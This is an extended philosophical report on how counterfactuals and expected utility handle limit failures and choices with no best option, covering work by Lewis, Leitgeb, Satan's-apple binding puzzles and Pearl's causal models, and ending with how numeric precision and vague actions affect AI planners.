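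Conditional probabilities can also reflect more than causes. Suppose she knows that the chance of an odd digit is 5/9 but, on a hunch, assigns a probability of 0.9 to an odd digit given that she takes the job. Lewis's formula then values the job at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = $9.20, while a formula that uses the chances directly gives $6.44. If she could have a sure $8 instead, the job would rank above it under Lewis's formula but below it under the other.

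Lewis did not apply his theory to agents who think they have foreknowledge of chance events, and he did not regard all such agents as irrational. In his letter he imagined someone who can spend all they have on armour before a battle. The armour would greatly improve their chances of survival, but they have trustworthy news from the future that they will survive. Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether buying the armour would be rational.

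### Expected utility from chances

Sobel's formula avoids these conditional probabilities:

U(A) = Σ P(v) × (Σ Ch(w | A) × V(w))

Ch(w | A) is the chance, at world v, that w would be actual if the agent did A. The inner sum over every w gives the value of A at v. The outer sum averages these values over the worlds v that the agent thinks might be actual.

With the possibly loose guide, the digit job is again worth $6.89 and the sliding job about $2.88. The formula now works even if the draughtswoman is certain that she will decline, because it uses only the chances that her act would produce, not her probability of performing it. She can also ignore her hunch.

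Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, gives an account of counterfactuals that fits this approach. On this account, A □→ B is true at a world if and only if the conditional chance of B given A is very high at that world, which in the formal theory means a chance of 1.

Leitgeb treats conditional chances as basic, using Popper functions, so that they can be defined even when the antecedent has zero chance. If I didn't play darts against my brother yesterday, the present chance that I played is zero. But if we are equally good, the conditional chance that I won, given that we played, is still about one half.

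This account removes the crowding towards an inch. Leitgeb discusses Hájek's example of being at least seven feet tall. The chance of a height between seven and eight feet is greater than the chance of one between eight and nine, but the chance of being exactly seven feet tall is probably zero. So it is false that if I were at least seven feet tall, I would be exactly seven feet tall. The line works the same way if the guide is tight:

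| If the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been... | Lewis's condition | Conditional chance | Leitgeb's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1.1 inches long | true | 1 | true |
| under 1.01 inches long | true | 0.1 | false |
| at least 1.01 inches long | false | 0.9 | false |
| some length other than 1.05 inches | true | 1 | true |

Leitgeb also has a notion of approximate truth, on which the third claim is true to degree 0.9. The account therefore spreads the chance over a range of lengths, most of it on lengths well away from an inch.

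A similar mistake can happen with time instead of length. In a story that Leitgeb takes from Jonathan Bennett, nobody stole my coat from a restaurant, but two people might have, one later than the other. The later potential thief always sells to a pawnbroker called Fence. If worlds that depart from actual history later are closer, then had my coat been stolen, it would now be in Fence's shop. The chances don't support this conclusion, since the earlier thief might have taken it instead.

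### Truth is not the right weight

Putting Leitgeb's counterfactuals into Stalnaker's formula would be a mistake. The chance of an odd digit is 5/9 and the chance of an even one is 4/9, so neither "the digit would be odd" nor "the digit would be even" is true. An agent who knows this gives each a probability of zero, so under the formula the digit job is again worth nothing.

Leitgeb distinguishes the probability that a counterfactual is true from its acceptability, which is the conditional chance that someone expects B to have given A. Dorothy Edgington had objected to theories of this kind that the two can differ. If a chance of 0.9 counts as very high, someone who knows that B has this chance given A is certain that the counterfactual is true, but only 90 per cent confident of B on the supposition of A. Leitgeb accepts that they can differ, but proves that when either number is close to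 1, the other is as well. The difference is therefore unimportant for deciding what to assert, but it matters for deciding whether to take a job, because calculating expected utility requires the expected chances of 5/9 and 4/9.

The calculation that used Lewis's condition valued the digit job with a tight guide at only p × $6.44, where p is her probability of taking it, because worlds where she declined contributed nothing. These chances also give those worlds a value. Sobel considered using centered chances, which are 1 or 0 in worlds where the agent performs the act, depending on whether the outcome occurs, and ordinary chances elsewhere. The job's value is then p × $6.44 + (1 − p) × $6.44, which is $6.44 whatever p is.

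Rabinowicz also favors centered chances but defines them differently. If someone declines a bet that a coin will land heads, and it then lands heads regardless of whether they bet, he holds that the chance that they would have won should be 1, not one half. The choice of definition affects what an act was actually worth but, except in unusual cases, not its expected utility.

### A limit assumption for probability distributions

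*A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B* (Leitgeb 2012) gives a second version of the theory that looks more like Lewis's. Each world has an ordering of probability distributions instead of an ordering of worlds. A □→ B is true if the probability of B given A approaches 1 as we move to closer distributions. Leitgeb proves this version equivalent to the one that uses conditional chances.

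Leitgeb's version of the limit assumption says that if any probability distributions give A a positive probability, at least one of them is closest. This is much easier to satisfy than the original assumption, because one distribution can cover infinitely many lengths. For example, the distribution that spreads the excess evenly from zero to a tenth of an inch can be closest even though no world is. Leitgeb also shows that any conditional chances the theory allows can come from an ordering that satisfies the assumption. Adopting the assumption therefore doesn't restrict the chances, but Leitgeb leaves open whether it is true.

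Another requirement, the *Convergence Assumption*, is that the probability of B given A converges to some number as the distributions get closer. Suppose that, given a line longer than an inch, one distribution makes the excess exactly 0.03 inches, a closer one makes it 0.02, the next 0.003 and so on. The probability of an odd digit then alternates endlessly between 1 and 0. The assumption excludes such an ordering, but the theory doesn't determine what the job would be worth if one occurred.

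The logic of the theory doesn't guarantee a spread of lengths either. Suppose that one distribution spreads the excess evenly up to a tenth of an inch, a closer one up to a hundredth, and so on. The probability of an odd digit is 5/9 on each of them, but for every n, the probability that the line is under 1 + 1/n inches long eventually reaches 1, so the lengths crowd towards an inch again. The formal theory allows this because it doesn't require chances to be countably additive, though in the draughtswoman's case the way her hand moves rules it out.

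### What the chance rule costs

On Leitgeb's account, a counterfactual with a true antecedent and a false consequent can be true. Before the draughtswoman starts drawing, it is true that if she drew a line longer than an inch, it would not be exactly 1.05 inches long, yet she might then draw one of exactly that length. Leitgeb accepts such exceptions, but many philosophers regard the inference from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B" as essential to the meaning of "if". The infinite conjunction principle also fails, unless one adds both the limit assumption for distributions and countable additivity. Neither failure matters much for decision theory, since an outcome with zero chance adds nothing to the expected value of a job.

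A more practical difficulty is that chances change over time. In an example by Luc Bovens that Leitgeb uses, Johann is deciding whether to invite Bettina to a party, and Ludwig will invite her if a coin lands heads. The counterfactual "If Johann didn't invite Bettina, she would still come" is false before the toss but true once the coin has landed heads. Johann should use the chances at the time of his decision.

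The more serious question is whether such chances always exist. Joyce's example is the child you would have if you had one more than you ever actually do. He says the facts don't settle the chance that this child would grow up to be a dentist. Hedden suspects that the same is true whenever there is no fact about what the outcome would be. If so, the chance rule can't be applied in the cases where we need it.

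I don't think the draughtswoman's case is that bad, because the physics of her hand and board might well determine the chances even though there is no particular length she would have drawn.

Objective probabilities might exist even if the laws are deterministic. Leitgeb points to Barry Loewer's proposal to use those of statistical mechanics, which cover all the microscopic states compatible with a decision and its large-scale surroundings.

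The machine with the dial is harder, since the chance of an odd digit depends on which setting she would choose, and there may be no definite chance of her choosing any given setting. The best reply is that her options are the particular settings, not "turn the dial past one inch", so she can compare those.

### Filters and ultrafilters

If every conditional chance is either 0 or 1, Leitgeb's account makes either A □→ B or A □→ not-B true for every B. The propositions with a chance of 1 given A then form an *ultrafilter*. Bacon describes a theory that starts from such sets without using chance. In this theory, an antecedent picks out one of these sets of propositions instead of a world, and A □→ B is true if B is in the set.

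To be a filter, the set must contain every proposition implied by any of its members, and the conjunction of any two of its members. Lewis's condition already gives us a filter for the line, made up of every proposition true at all lengths between an inch and some greater length. This filter contains "the line is under 1.01 inches long", but neither "the digit is odd" nor "the digit is even".

An ultrafilter also contains exactly one of B and not-B for every proposition B. We can think of building one by starting with Lewis's filter and going through the propositions. Whenever the filter contains neither B nor not-B, we add one that is consistent with everything already in it. There are infinitely many of these choices and no general rule for making them, so the proof that this is possible uses the axiom of choice, which guarantees that a suitable set exists without constructing one.

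An ultrafilter gives a job a single value if there are limits to how much the job can pay. The digit job pays between $2 and $10. The ultrafilter contains either "it pays $6 or less" or "it pays more than $6", but not both. Whichever half it selects, we can divide that half in two and ask again. The ranges shrink towards one number, and that number is the value of the job at the world in question. The agent then averages over the worlds she thinks might be actual:

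U(A) = Σ P(w) × (the value that the ultrafilter for A at w gives)

If the payments are unbounded, there may be no such number. Suppose a job pays $1 divided by the excess in inches, so that an excess of 0.01 earns $100 and an excess of 0.001 earns $1,000. For any sum, the ultrafilter contains the proposition that the job pays more than that sum.

The ultrafilter gives the sliding job an ordinary number as its value, exactly $3. For every sum below $3, the ultrafilter contains "it pays more than that", so the ranges shrink towards $3. On this method, the draughtswoman should therefore be indifferent between the job and a sure $3, although the job pays less than $3 in every world where she takes it. Swanson's method correctly ranks the sure $3 above the job but violates the continuity axiom.

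For the digit job, the ranges shrink towards $10 if the ultrafilter contains "the digit is odd" and towards $2 if it contains "the digit is even". Lewis's filter is compatible with both, so both kinds of ultrafilter fully respect closeness and the choice between them is arbitrary. Yet the job is better than a sure $5 under the first kind and worse under the second.

The arbitrariness can also lead her to choose the client who pays less. The second client pays a dollar more than the first for any given line, but each client has a separate ultrafilter. If the first client's ultrafilter contains "odd" and the second's contains "even", she values the jobs at $10 and $3 and chooses the first client. Swanson's method only failed to recommend the second. One could require the two ultrafilters to agree about lengths, but the rules for ultrafilters don't.

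She might instead divide her confidence among ultrafilters. If she gives a probability of 5/9 to those that contain "odd", the digit job is worth $6.44, as it should be. But the 5/9 comes from the chances, and dividing her confidence doesn't help with the sliding job. That job is worth $3 on every ultrafilter that respects closeness, and so on every average of them. To reach $2.90, she would have to use ultrafilters that ignore closeness. She could use those that contain everything true at one particular world, for example, but weighting them by the chances of those worlds amounts to using the chance rule.

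### What each rule asks the agent to know

To use Lewis's rule, the draughtswoman needs a list of causal hypotheses, a probability for each, and an opinion about what will happen if she takes the job and a given hypothesis is true. She doesn't need to believe in objective chances if she can say in some other way what she influences. So an agent can use the rule for questions like Joyce's about the future dentist, where she may have opinions but no chances to base them on. The draughtswoman also has to leave open that she might take the job.

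She can use the chance rule even if she is certain that she won't take the option, but she has to estimate the chances that taking it would produce. A notebook of past lines would help her with either rule. A hundred careful measurements would show roughly how the excess varies, and comparing days when the guide was tight with days when it was loose would show how much the guide affects the excess.

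No record of measurements could show her which ultrafilter to use. Even if she measured her lines to six decimal places, the excesses too small for her to detect would include some with odd first digits and some with even ones, and the ultrafilter's result depends entirely on those excesses.

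## When there is no best option

The draughtswoman with the dial can compare exact settings instead of asking what would happen if she turned the dial past one inch. This solves the problem for the digit job, where an excess of 0.03 inches pays $10 and no setting pays more. In the sliding job, an excess of x inches pays 3 − 2x dollars, so she knows what every setting is worth, but no setting is best because halving the excess always pays more.

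A limit failure leaves an act without a clear value because, for every world where the agent performs it, there is a closer world where the agent also performs it. In a no-best-option case, every option has a clear value, but another option is always better. Both cases involve a ranking with no best element, and Swanson includes maximizing theories of ethics and practical reason among those that wrongly assume there is one.

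In a simple case with no best option, an agent names a whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n units of utility. Naming 10 yields 0.9 and naming 100 yields 0.99, but no number yields 1. This case need not involve a limit failure, since there may well be a closest world where she names 100. Conversely, if the draughtswoman draws freehand and must choose between the digit job and a sure $5, a limit failure occurs with only two options. A LessWrong post, *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, uses a similar case, in which you name any r greater than 0 and receive 1 − r, to show that the lack of a best option comes from the range of options and doesn't require unbounded utility.

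Logicians who study obligation also have a "limit assumption", which is that there is a best option. Muñoz, in *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, describes a dial that runs from 0 to 1. Either end brings disaster, and in between, higher settings are better, so no setting is best. If our only duty is to choose the best option, we have no duty even to avoid the two ends.

We could adapt Lewis's condition to say that a feature is obligatory if some option has it and every better option has it too. This rules out both ends of the dial, but it also requires a setting above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on for every number below 1. Nobody can fulfil all of these duties together, just as the consequences the condition gave for counterfactuals could not all be true together.

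Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, traces such cases to sets of options that are not compact, which roughly means that a series of options can get closer and closer to something that isn't itself an option. If you can have any sum from $0 up to but not including $100, there is no best choice. If you can also have exactly $100, that is the best choice, just as changing "longer than an inch" to "at least an inch" gave us a closest world.

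### Satan's apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden, and staying there matters more to her than any amount of apple.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) assigns values to the outcomes in the story. Piece 1 is half the apple and worth 1/2, piece 2 is worth 1/4, piece 3 is worth 1/8, and so on, which makes the whole apple worth 1. Leaving the Garden is worth −10.

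| Pieces Eve takes | Total utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first | 0.5 |
| The first two | 0.75 |
| The first ten | 0.999 |
| All except the first | −9.5 |
| All | −9 |

Satan asks Eve to consider piece 1 on its own. If she takes only finitely many of the others, she can take piece 1 and still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave whether or not she takes piece 1. She gains 1/2 by taking it in either case, so taking it dominates refusing it. The same argument applies to every other piece. Nobody could follow both rules every day in Yablo's Button, but Eve can follow Satan's advice about every piece, and doing so leaves her with −9.

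Suppose first that Eve decides about all the pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that a dominant choice about one piece need not be part of a rational choice about all of them. They use the example of dressing for a party to explain why we expect otherwise. Suppose you have finitely many outfits, and your green pants improve any outfit. Some outfit must be best, and it must include the green pants, or else you could improve it by swapping them in. This argument works only if there is a best outfit. Eve has no best set of pieces, because she loses the Garden if she takes infinitely many, and she can improve any finite set by adding another piece.

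### Agents who cannot bind themselves

Now suppose that Satan offers the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. What Eve should do depends on whether she can bind herself, that is, irrevocably commit to a plan. If she can, she is in the same position as when she decided all at once. She has many good plans, such as taking the first million pieces and no others, but no best one.

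If she can't bind herself, whether she should take a piece depends on how taking it would affect her later choices. If taking piece 1 would cause her to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But this reason for refusing holds only if the influence is extremely reliable. If she refuses piece 1 but still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later piece, she is practically certain to accept infinitely many.

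Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve is sure her present choice has no influence on later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece and so lose the Garden. Merely intending to stop after a million doesn't help, because when Satan offers the next piece, she still does better by taking it. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. On this view, agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

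Meacham objects to the principle behind this diagnosis, which is that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different decision. The fact that she would do well in that decision doesn't justify the advice the theory gives her in her actual situation.

Meacham also shows that the principle is awkward for causal decision theorists, who include Arntzenius and colleagues. When critics complain that one-boxers end up richer, causal decision theorists often reply that evidential decision theorists also take both boxes and end up poor in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. But evidential decision theorists would commit to taking one box before seeing the contents if they could bind themselves, so their poverty doesn't count against them under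 the principle. Causal decision theorists can't use this excuse in the original problem if the prediction was made before they were born, because they would take both boxes even if they could bind themselves.

One might still defend the principle if no rule could save an agent who can't bind herself. Meacham replies with "cohesive" decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the plan that looked best from her initial point of view. Doing so takes no special willpower.

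For Eve, however, no plan looks best, so the rule has to accept plans that are good enough. Each piece belongs to some good enough plan, such as taking the first N pieces for a large N. If Eve may consult a different plan for each piece, the rule permits her to take every piece. The rule prevents this only if she applies "good enough" to a whole plan and then keeps to that plan. Meacham grants that cohesive theories only permit her to stop, whereas some rival theories of planning require her to stop if she has already planned to.

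### A limit choice far worse than the choices approaching it

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) find a "discontinuity at infinity" in Eve's decision. Let Aₙ be the plan of taking the first n pieces, and let A be the plan of taking them all. Rubio (2017) restates their condition in *God Meets Satan's Apple*: each Aₙ is worse than the next, and the plans approach A, but the utility of A is lower than the limit of the utilities of the Aₙ. In Meacham's version, the utilities of the Aₙ are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with a limit of 1, while the utility of A is −9.

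The agent who names a number is in less danger, because there is no infinite number for her to name. The draughtswoman can set her dial to the limit, which is a bad choice. Her pay approaches $3 as the line's excess over an inch shrinks, but a line of exactly an inch doesn't qualify for the job and pays nothing.

Rubio considers a way out for Eve, who could take pieces for ever at a steady pace and never have infinitely many. This wouldn't help in another of Bartha and colleagues' puzzles, where St Peter lets you choose how many days to spend in heaven by making one mark per day in an endless notebook. You have to make the marks in hell, so if you keep adding them, you never leave.

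Philosophers often argue that an agent with circular preferences is irrational because she is open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to her but together leave her worse off. Bartha and colleagues show that agents like Eve, whose preferences have no obvious defect, are also open to money pumps. They conclude that if solutions such as binding fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

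Kowalczyk replies that we need to ask whether the outcomes approach the bad one. They don't if Eve vanishes from the Garden at one o'clock after accepting every piece, because with any finite number of pieces she stays for good. Her options are then not compact, and she may be in a dilemma where nothing is permissible. In another version, each piece also shortens her remaining time in the Garden. The first piece cuts it from eternity to half an hour, the second to a quarter of an hour, and so on. These outcomes do approach expulsion, but an Eve who accepts every piece keeps giving up half her remaining time for smaller and smaller slivers of apple, and it is reasonable to blame her preferences.

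The reply limits what the story proves about money pumps, but it gives Eve no advice in the case where she vanishes suddenly. She would surely do better to take ten pieces than all of them.

### Settling for good enough

Meacham proposes that an agent should choose the best option if there is one. If there isn't, but the options' expected utilities have a lowest upper bound, any option within a small margin of that bound is permissible. With a margin of 0.001, the agent who receives 1 − 1/n for naming n may name any number from 1,000 up, and Eve may take the first ten pieces. The draughtswoman can get within a cent of $3 by setting an excess of at most 0.005 inches.

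The size of the margin is arbitrary, and so is the unit of utility. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 changes nothing that matters to Eve, but a margin of 0.001 then excludes plans that it used to allow. She can avoid this by setting the margin as a fraction of some difference she cares about, such as a thousandth of the difference between no apple and a whole one. Kowalczyk points out that a percentage of the best possible value wouldn't work if value has no natural zero.

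The rule also conflicts with the principle that removing other options never makes a permissible option impermissible, which Rubio describes as generally accepted. Naming 1,000 is permissible when every number is available, but if only 1,000 and 2,000 remain, the rule requires 2,000. Any rule that permits some number n and always requires the better of two options has this problem, because n + 1 is better than n. Giving up the principle seems the least bad response, because "You could have done better" is a fair criticism of someone who picks the worse of two options, but is true of everyone when every number is available.

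A margin needs an upper bound, and some cases have none. In an example that Muñoz takes from Christoph Fehige, John can save n people from starvation by naming n. For unbounded cases, Meacham permits any option above some very high threshold. But if the threshold were a million lives, John would be permitted to stop there even though he could just as easily save two million. Arntzenius and colleagues would only rank the options in such a case, so a higher number is always a better choice but no number is the right one.

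When there is a bound, aiming for "good enough" is usable advice. We might try to value a freehand job the same way, by considering only worlds where the excess is below some small margin.

| Worlds with an excess below | Sliding job pays | Digit job pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 inches | $2.98 to $3 | $2 or $10 |
| 0.0001 inches | $2.9998 to $3 | $2 or $10 |
| 0.000001 inches | $2.999998 to $3 | $2 or $10 |

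For the sliding job, a smaller margin gives a more precise value, though still not the $2.90 that the draughtswoman earns on average. For the digit job, the two payments remain $8 apart however small the margin is. If she could have a sure $5 instead, no margin would determine which she should choose.

She can't avoid this by rejecting the details of Lewis's theory. *The Subjunctive Conditional Law of Excluded Middle* relies on a weaker assumption: if every world where she does the job and earns $10 has a closer one where she does the job but doesn't earn $10, then it is false that she would earn $10 if she did the job. The same goes for $2.

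The margin works for Eve because she chooses which plan in the series to follow. The draughtswoman doesn't choose which of the ever closer worlds would be actual if she drew freehand, so it makes no sense for her to "settle for" a world that pays $10.

### A decision with both problems

In an example original to this report, a client offers the draughtswoman the digit job with a bonus. Before she draws the line freehand, she names a whole number n, and the client adds 1 − 1/n dollars to her pay. She can take a sure $5 instead.

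Whatever number n she names, there is no closest world where she draws the line, and her pay alternates endlessly between 11 − 1/n and 3 − 1/n dollars as the worlds get closer. Whatever line she draws, a higher number would have paid more. If she takes the job and is willing to give up as much as a tenth of a cent of the bonus, she should name at least 1,000. But naming 1,000 pays either $10.999 or $2.999, so she still doesn't know whether to take the job.

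Swanson's method doesn't even let her accept that 1,001 is a better number than 1,000, for the same reason it couldn't recommend the client who pays a dollar more. Some interpretations select an odd digit for the number 7 and an even digit for every other number. On those interpretations, naming 7 is the best option, at about $10.86.

She can solve both problems if she works out the chances first. If the guide on her board is tight and the number she names doesn't affect her hand, the chance of an odd digit is 5/9 for every n. Naming n is then worth 6.44 + 1 − 1/n dollars, which beats the sure $5 for every n and approaches $7.44. There is still no best number, but her margin over the $5 now has a definite upper bound, and naming 1,000 brings her within a tenth of a cent of it.

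## What this means for an AI agent comparing its possible actions

A program that chooses from a finite list of actions and represents the world with a finite list of states can't run into a limit failure, because a limit failure requires infinitely many worlds. Computers usually store numbers to a fixed precision, so even lengths and doses have a finite number of possible values. But a program that reasons about real numbers symbolically can face the same endless sequence as the draughtswoman.

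A whole-number distance between worlds also removes the problem, even if there are infinitely many worlds, because every non-empty set of whole numbers has a smallest member. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes earlier research that explains a machine's decisions with alternative courses of action that differ from the original in at most k steps. Suppose a machine gave a patient 5 ml of a drug. Giving 6 ml or 9 ml would each have changed one step, so the two alternatives are equally close. The limit failure has become a tie, which the machine still needs a way to handle.

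Corrêa and de Oliveira (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity*, propose a distance based on the shortest program that turns a description of one world into a description of another. They convert program lengths into a score between 0 and 1, and argue that closeness reaches a limit when worlds differ only in random respects, since no program can compress random differences. This argument doesn't obviously apply to the line, whose length need not be random. A better reason to expect a closest world on their measure is that they describe worlds with finite strings of digits, only finitely many strings have short programs, and strings with very long programs score close to 1. But the measure no longer tracks length, since 1.1 inches takes a shorter program to write down than a length with twenty arbitrary digits, even if the second is much nearer to an inch. Corrêa and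 de Oliveira also acknowledge that no algorithm can compute the measure in general.

### How the step size can decide the answer

If a machine considers only the closest case, its decision can depend on how it stores numbers. The digit job pays the draughtswoman $10 if the first non-zero digit after the decimal point is odd and $2 if it is even. In the common 32-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so the digit is 1 and the job pays $10. In the 64-bit format, the next number is about 1.00000000000000022, so the digit is 2 and the job pays $2. If the alternative is a sure $5, the machine should accept the job with 32-bit numbers and decline the same job with 64-bit numbers.

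A machine can also get a consistent answer that is wrong. Suppose a planning program controls a patient's medication. It can keep the dose at 5 ml or order "more than 5 ml", in which case a separate dosing routine sets the exact amount. The closest case is 5.1 ml if doses come in steps of 0.1 ml, or 5.01 ml if they come in steps of 0.01 ml, but the routine might never give either dose. Suppose that for patients like this one, it gives 5.5 ml 30 per cent of the time, 6 ml 50 per cent of the time and 7 ml 20 per cent of the time. Each extra millilitre brings pain relief worth 4 units, but any dose above 6 ml has side effects that subtract 25 units. Staying at 5 ml is worth 0.

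| How the program evaluates "more than 5 ml" | Doses it considers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Closest case, in steps of 0.1 ml | 5.1 ml | 0.4 |
| Closest case, in steps of 0.01 ml | 5.01 ml | 0.04 |
| Average over probable doses | 5.5, 6 and 7 ml | −0.8 |

The average is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × (8 − 25) = −0.8, so the program should stay at 5 ml. It would raise the dose if it used either closest-case calculation. Smaller steps don't help, because they only bring the imagined dose nearer to 5 ml, where there are no side effects.

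The program would do better if it could order exact doses, since 6 ml has a value of 4. But planners often have to choose between rough descriptions such as "brake harder" and "ask the user", because comparing every exact version would take too long.

### Setting a variable to a value or to a range

Many AI researchers evaluate actions with structural causal models, which don't use closeness between worlds. Such a model has a set of variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others in the model. In the medication example, the patient's pain affects the dose, and both pain and dose affect recovery. To find out what would happen if the dose were 6 ml, we replace the equation for the dose with "dose = 6", keep the other equations and solve them. The patient's pain stays as it was, since the dose doesn't affect earlier pain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation,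 called an intervention, as do(X = x). An intervention can set any exact dose, even if doses vary continuously.

"More than 5 ml" doesn't specify which equation to put in. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, makes this point about the policy "exercise at least 30 minutes daily". To evaluate it, we need a further rule that gives the probability of each exact amount of exercise in each set of circumstances, and we may learn nothing about those probabilities from past behaviour.

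Medical statisticians have the same problem. In *Nonparametric estimation of the causal effect of a stochastic threshold-based intervention* (2021), van der Laan, Zhang and Gilbert point out that many different interventions would put someone above a given threshold and can have different results. Their rule keeps the value of anyone already at or above the threshold. It gives everyone else a value drawn at random from people above the threshold with the same baseline characteristics. They applied the method to antibody levels in two trials of a dengue vaccine.

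Other studies use other rules. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) describes an intervention that moves every value outside a boundary to one constant. *Long-term memory effects of an incremental blood pressure intervention* considers lowering the blood pressure of people above a cut-off, and treats the size of the reduction as uncertain. The medication program would repeat the closest-case mistake if it moved every dose to the smallest one above 5 ml, but would get the average of −0.8 if it drew from past doses above 5 ml. Drawing from past doses requires a record of similar patients who received more than 5 ml, and assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both their dose and their recovery.

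Pearl uses an example about taxi drivers to show why the circumstances matter. A town has three restaurants. Ten per cent of drivers take every customer to restaurant 3. The other 90 per cent take eight customers in nine to restaurant 1 and the rest to restaurant 2. Overall, 80 per cent of customers go to restaurant 1 and 10 per cent to each of the others. Where would a customer end up after telling the driver to go to either restaurant 2 or 3?

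- Restaurants 2 and 3 are equally popular overall, so if we keep that ratio, each has a probability of 0.5.
- If each driver follows their own habits, the 90 per cent who never go to restaurant 3 would all choose restaurant 2, which then has a probability of 0.9.

The second calculation is a version of imaging, which moves probability to the closest worlds. Pearl treats all worlds with the same history before the act as equally close, and divides the probability between them in proportion to how probable they already were. This would also prevent a limit failure in the medication example, though Pearl doesn't discuss one, because worlds with doses of 5.01 ml and 7 ml would be equally close if they shared a past. But if the program were certain that it would stay at 5 ml, it would have no proportions to use.

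Pearl also considers a more cautious reply in defense of causal models, which is to give only the range of results from the exact interventions. For the three doses the routine uses, that range runs from −17 to 4, which is too wide to determine whether the program should raise the dose.

### Causal models as orderings of worlds

Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, proves that every causal model without feedback corresponds to an ordering of worlds in which the closest world where X = x is the one we get by setting X to x and solving the model's equations. Conversely, each suitable ordering corresponds to a causal model without feedback.

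One of Halpern's examples is a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and a dropped match. In the closest world without the match, lightning still strikes, but the forest burns only if lightning alone was enough to start the fire. The equations that describe how the fire depends on its causes therefore determine which world is closest.

Halpern considers only finitely many worlds, so every possible antecedent has a closest world. Halpern justifies this with an earlier proof that any formula of the language that can be true at all can be true in a structure with finitely many worlds. This is a good reason when the aim is to find which formulas are logically valid, but it doesn't help the medication program, which has to work out what would follow from a real dose and can get different answers from different finite lists.

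The correspondence also excludes antecedents that contain "or", and it fails for some models with feedback. Halpern constructs a model with three switches, all off, in which:

- turning on switch 1 turns on switch 2 but not switch 3;
- turning on switch 2 turns on switch 3 but not switch 1;
- turning on switch 3 turns on switch 1 but not switch 2.

No ordering of worlds can reproduce this. Consider a closest world where at least one switch is on, and suppose switch 1 is on there. This must also be a closest world where switch 1 is on, so switch 2 is on and switch 3 is off. But then it is also a closest world where switch 2 is on, so switch 3 must be on, a contradiction. The same argument works if we start with another switch. Halpern knows of no interesting real situation with this structure, so the exception may not matter much in practice.

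Later work allows less exact antecedents, such as "X is not 0". Under the rule for causal models in Halpern and Pass's *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), a counterfactual with this antecedent is true if at least one permitted value of X would make its then-clause true. Suppose X can be 0, 1 or 2, and Y always equals X. If X is actually 0, the rule makes it true that if X were not 0, Y would be 1, and also that Y would be 2. Halpern and Pass concede that the rule seems somewhat ad hoc, but they adopt it because it makes their definition of causation agree with an earlier one. It would be a poor guide to action. If the medication program used it, the program would conclude both that a dose above 5 ml would be safe, because 6 ml would be, and that such a dose would have serious side effects, because 7 ml would.

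In an example from Halpern and Pass, Bob can run away from a bomb or try to defuse it by entering a 100-digit code. Suppose he runs and the bomb explodes. On the earlier definition, his running caused the explosion, since some code would have defused the bomb. If we look at the closest world where he stays, whether running caused the explosion depends on which code he would have entered, and so on whether he knew the right one. Halpern and Pass think this is arguably more reasonable when the code is long. The medication program likewise needs to know which dose the routine would give, not just that a good dose exists.

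In *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, Rosella and Sprenger (2023) instead evaluate "if A or B were so, C would be so" by taking a weighted average of the probability of C over the models that result from the different ways of making "A or B" true. Kuroki (2017), in *Counterfactual Reasoning with Disjunctive Knowledge in a Linear Structural Equation Model*, studies suppositions such as "had the patient taken either drug A or drug B" in models with linear equations. A weighted average could be extended to a continuous range of doses, but we would need a probability distribution over the whole range, and the answer would depend on which distribution we chose.

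### How AI agents evaluate actions they don't take

Shaffer (2008) argues in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals* that planning by humans or machines requires probabilities for claims about what each act would lead to, and that nobody has found a coherent way to assign them. Recent systems mostly avoid this problem by trying out the possible acts or simulating them.

Many of the alternatives an agent compares are specified exactly. When an action fails, the system in *COUNTERMEM* (2026) generates up to four versions of it, each with one part changed, such as a condition in a database query or a step in a proof. A checker then tests them. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) treats an untaken action as an intervention with an exact value. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures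 the harm an AI expects from a decision by comparing that decision with a specified default, using the AI's internal model.

The agents in *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) have a problem more like the medication program's. They use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. At each step, a separate controller chooses between asking the user a question, searching for information, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. "Ask the user" doesn't specify the wording of the question, just as "more than 5 ml" doesn't specify the dose.

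To train the controller, Liu and colleagues saved the state of the environment at 1,036 decision points and made a copy for each permitted type of action. In each copy, they required the language model to take that type of action for one turn, then let it finish the task as usual. They scored the 3,115 outcomes for success, cost and serious errors. This method avoids the problem with step sizes because the language model supplies the details, so the outcome reflects something the agent would plausibly do, whether or not it resembles what actually happened.

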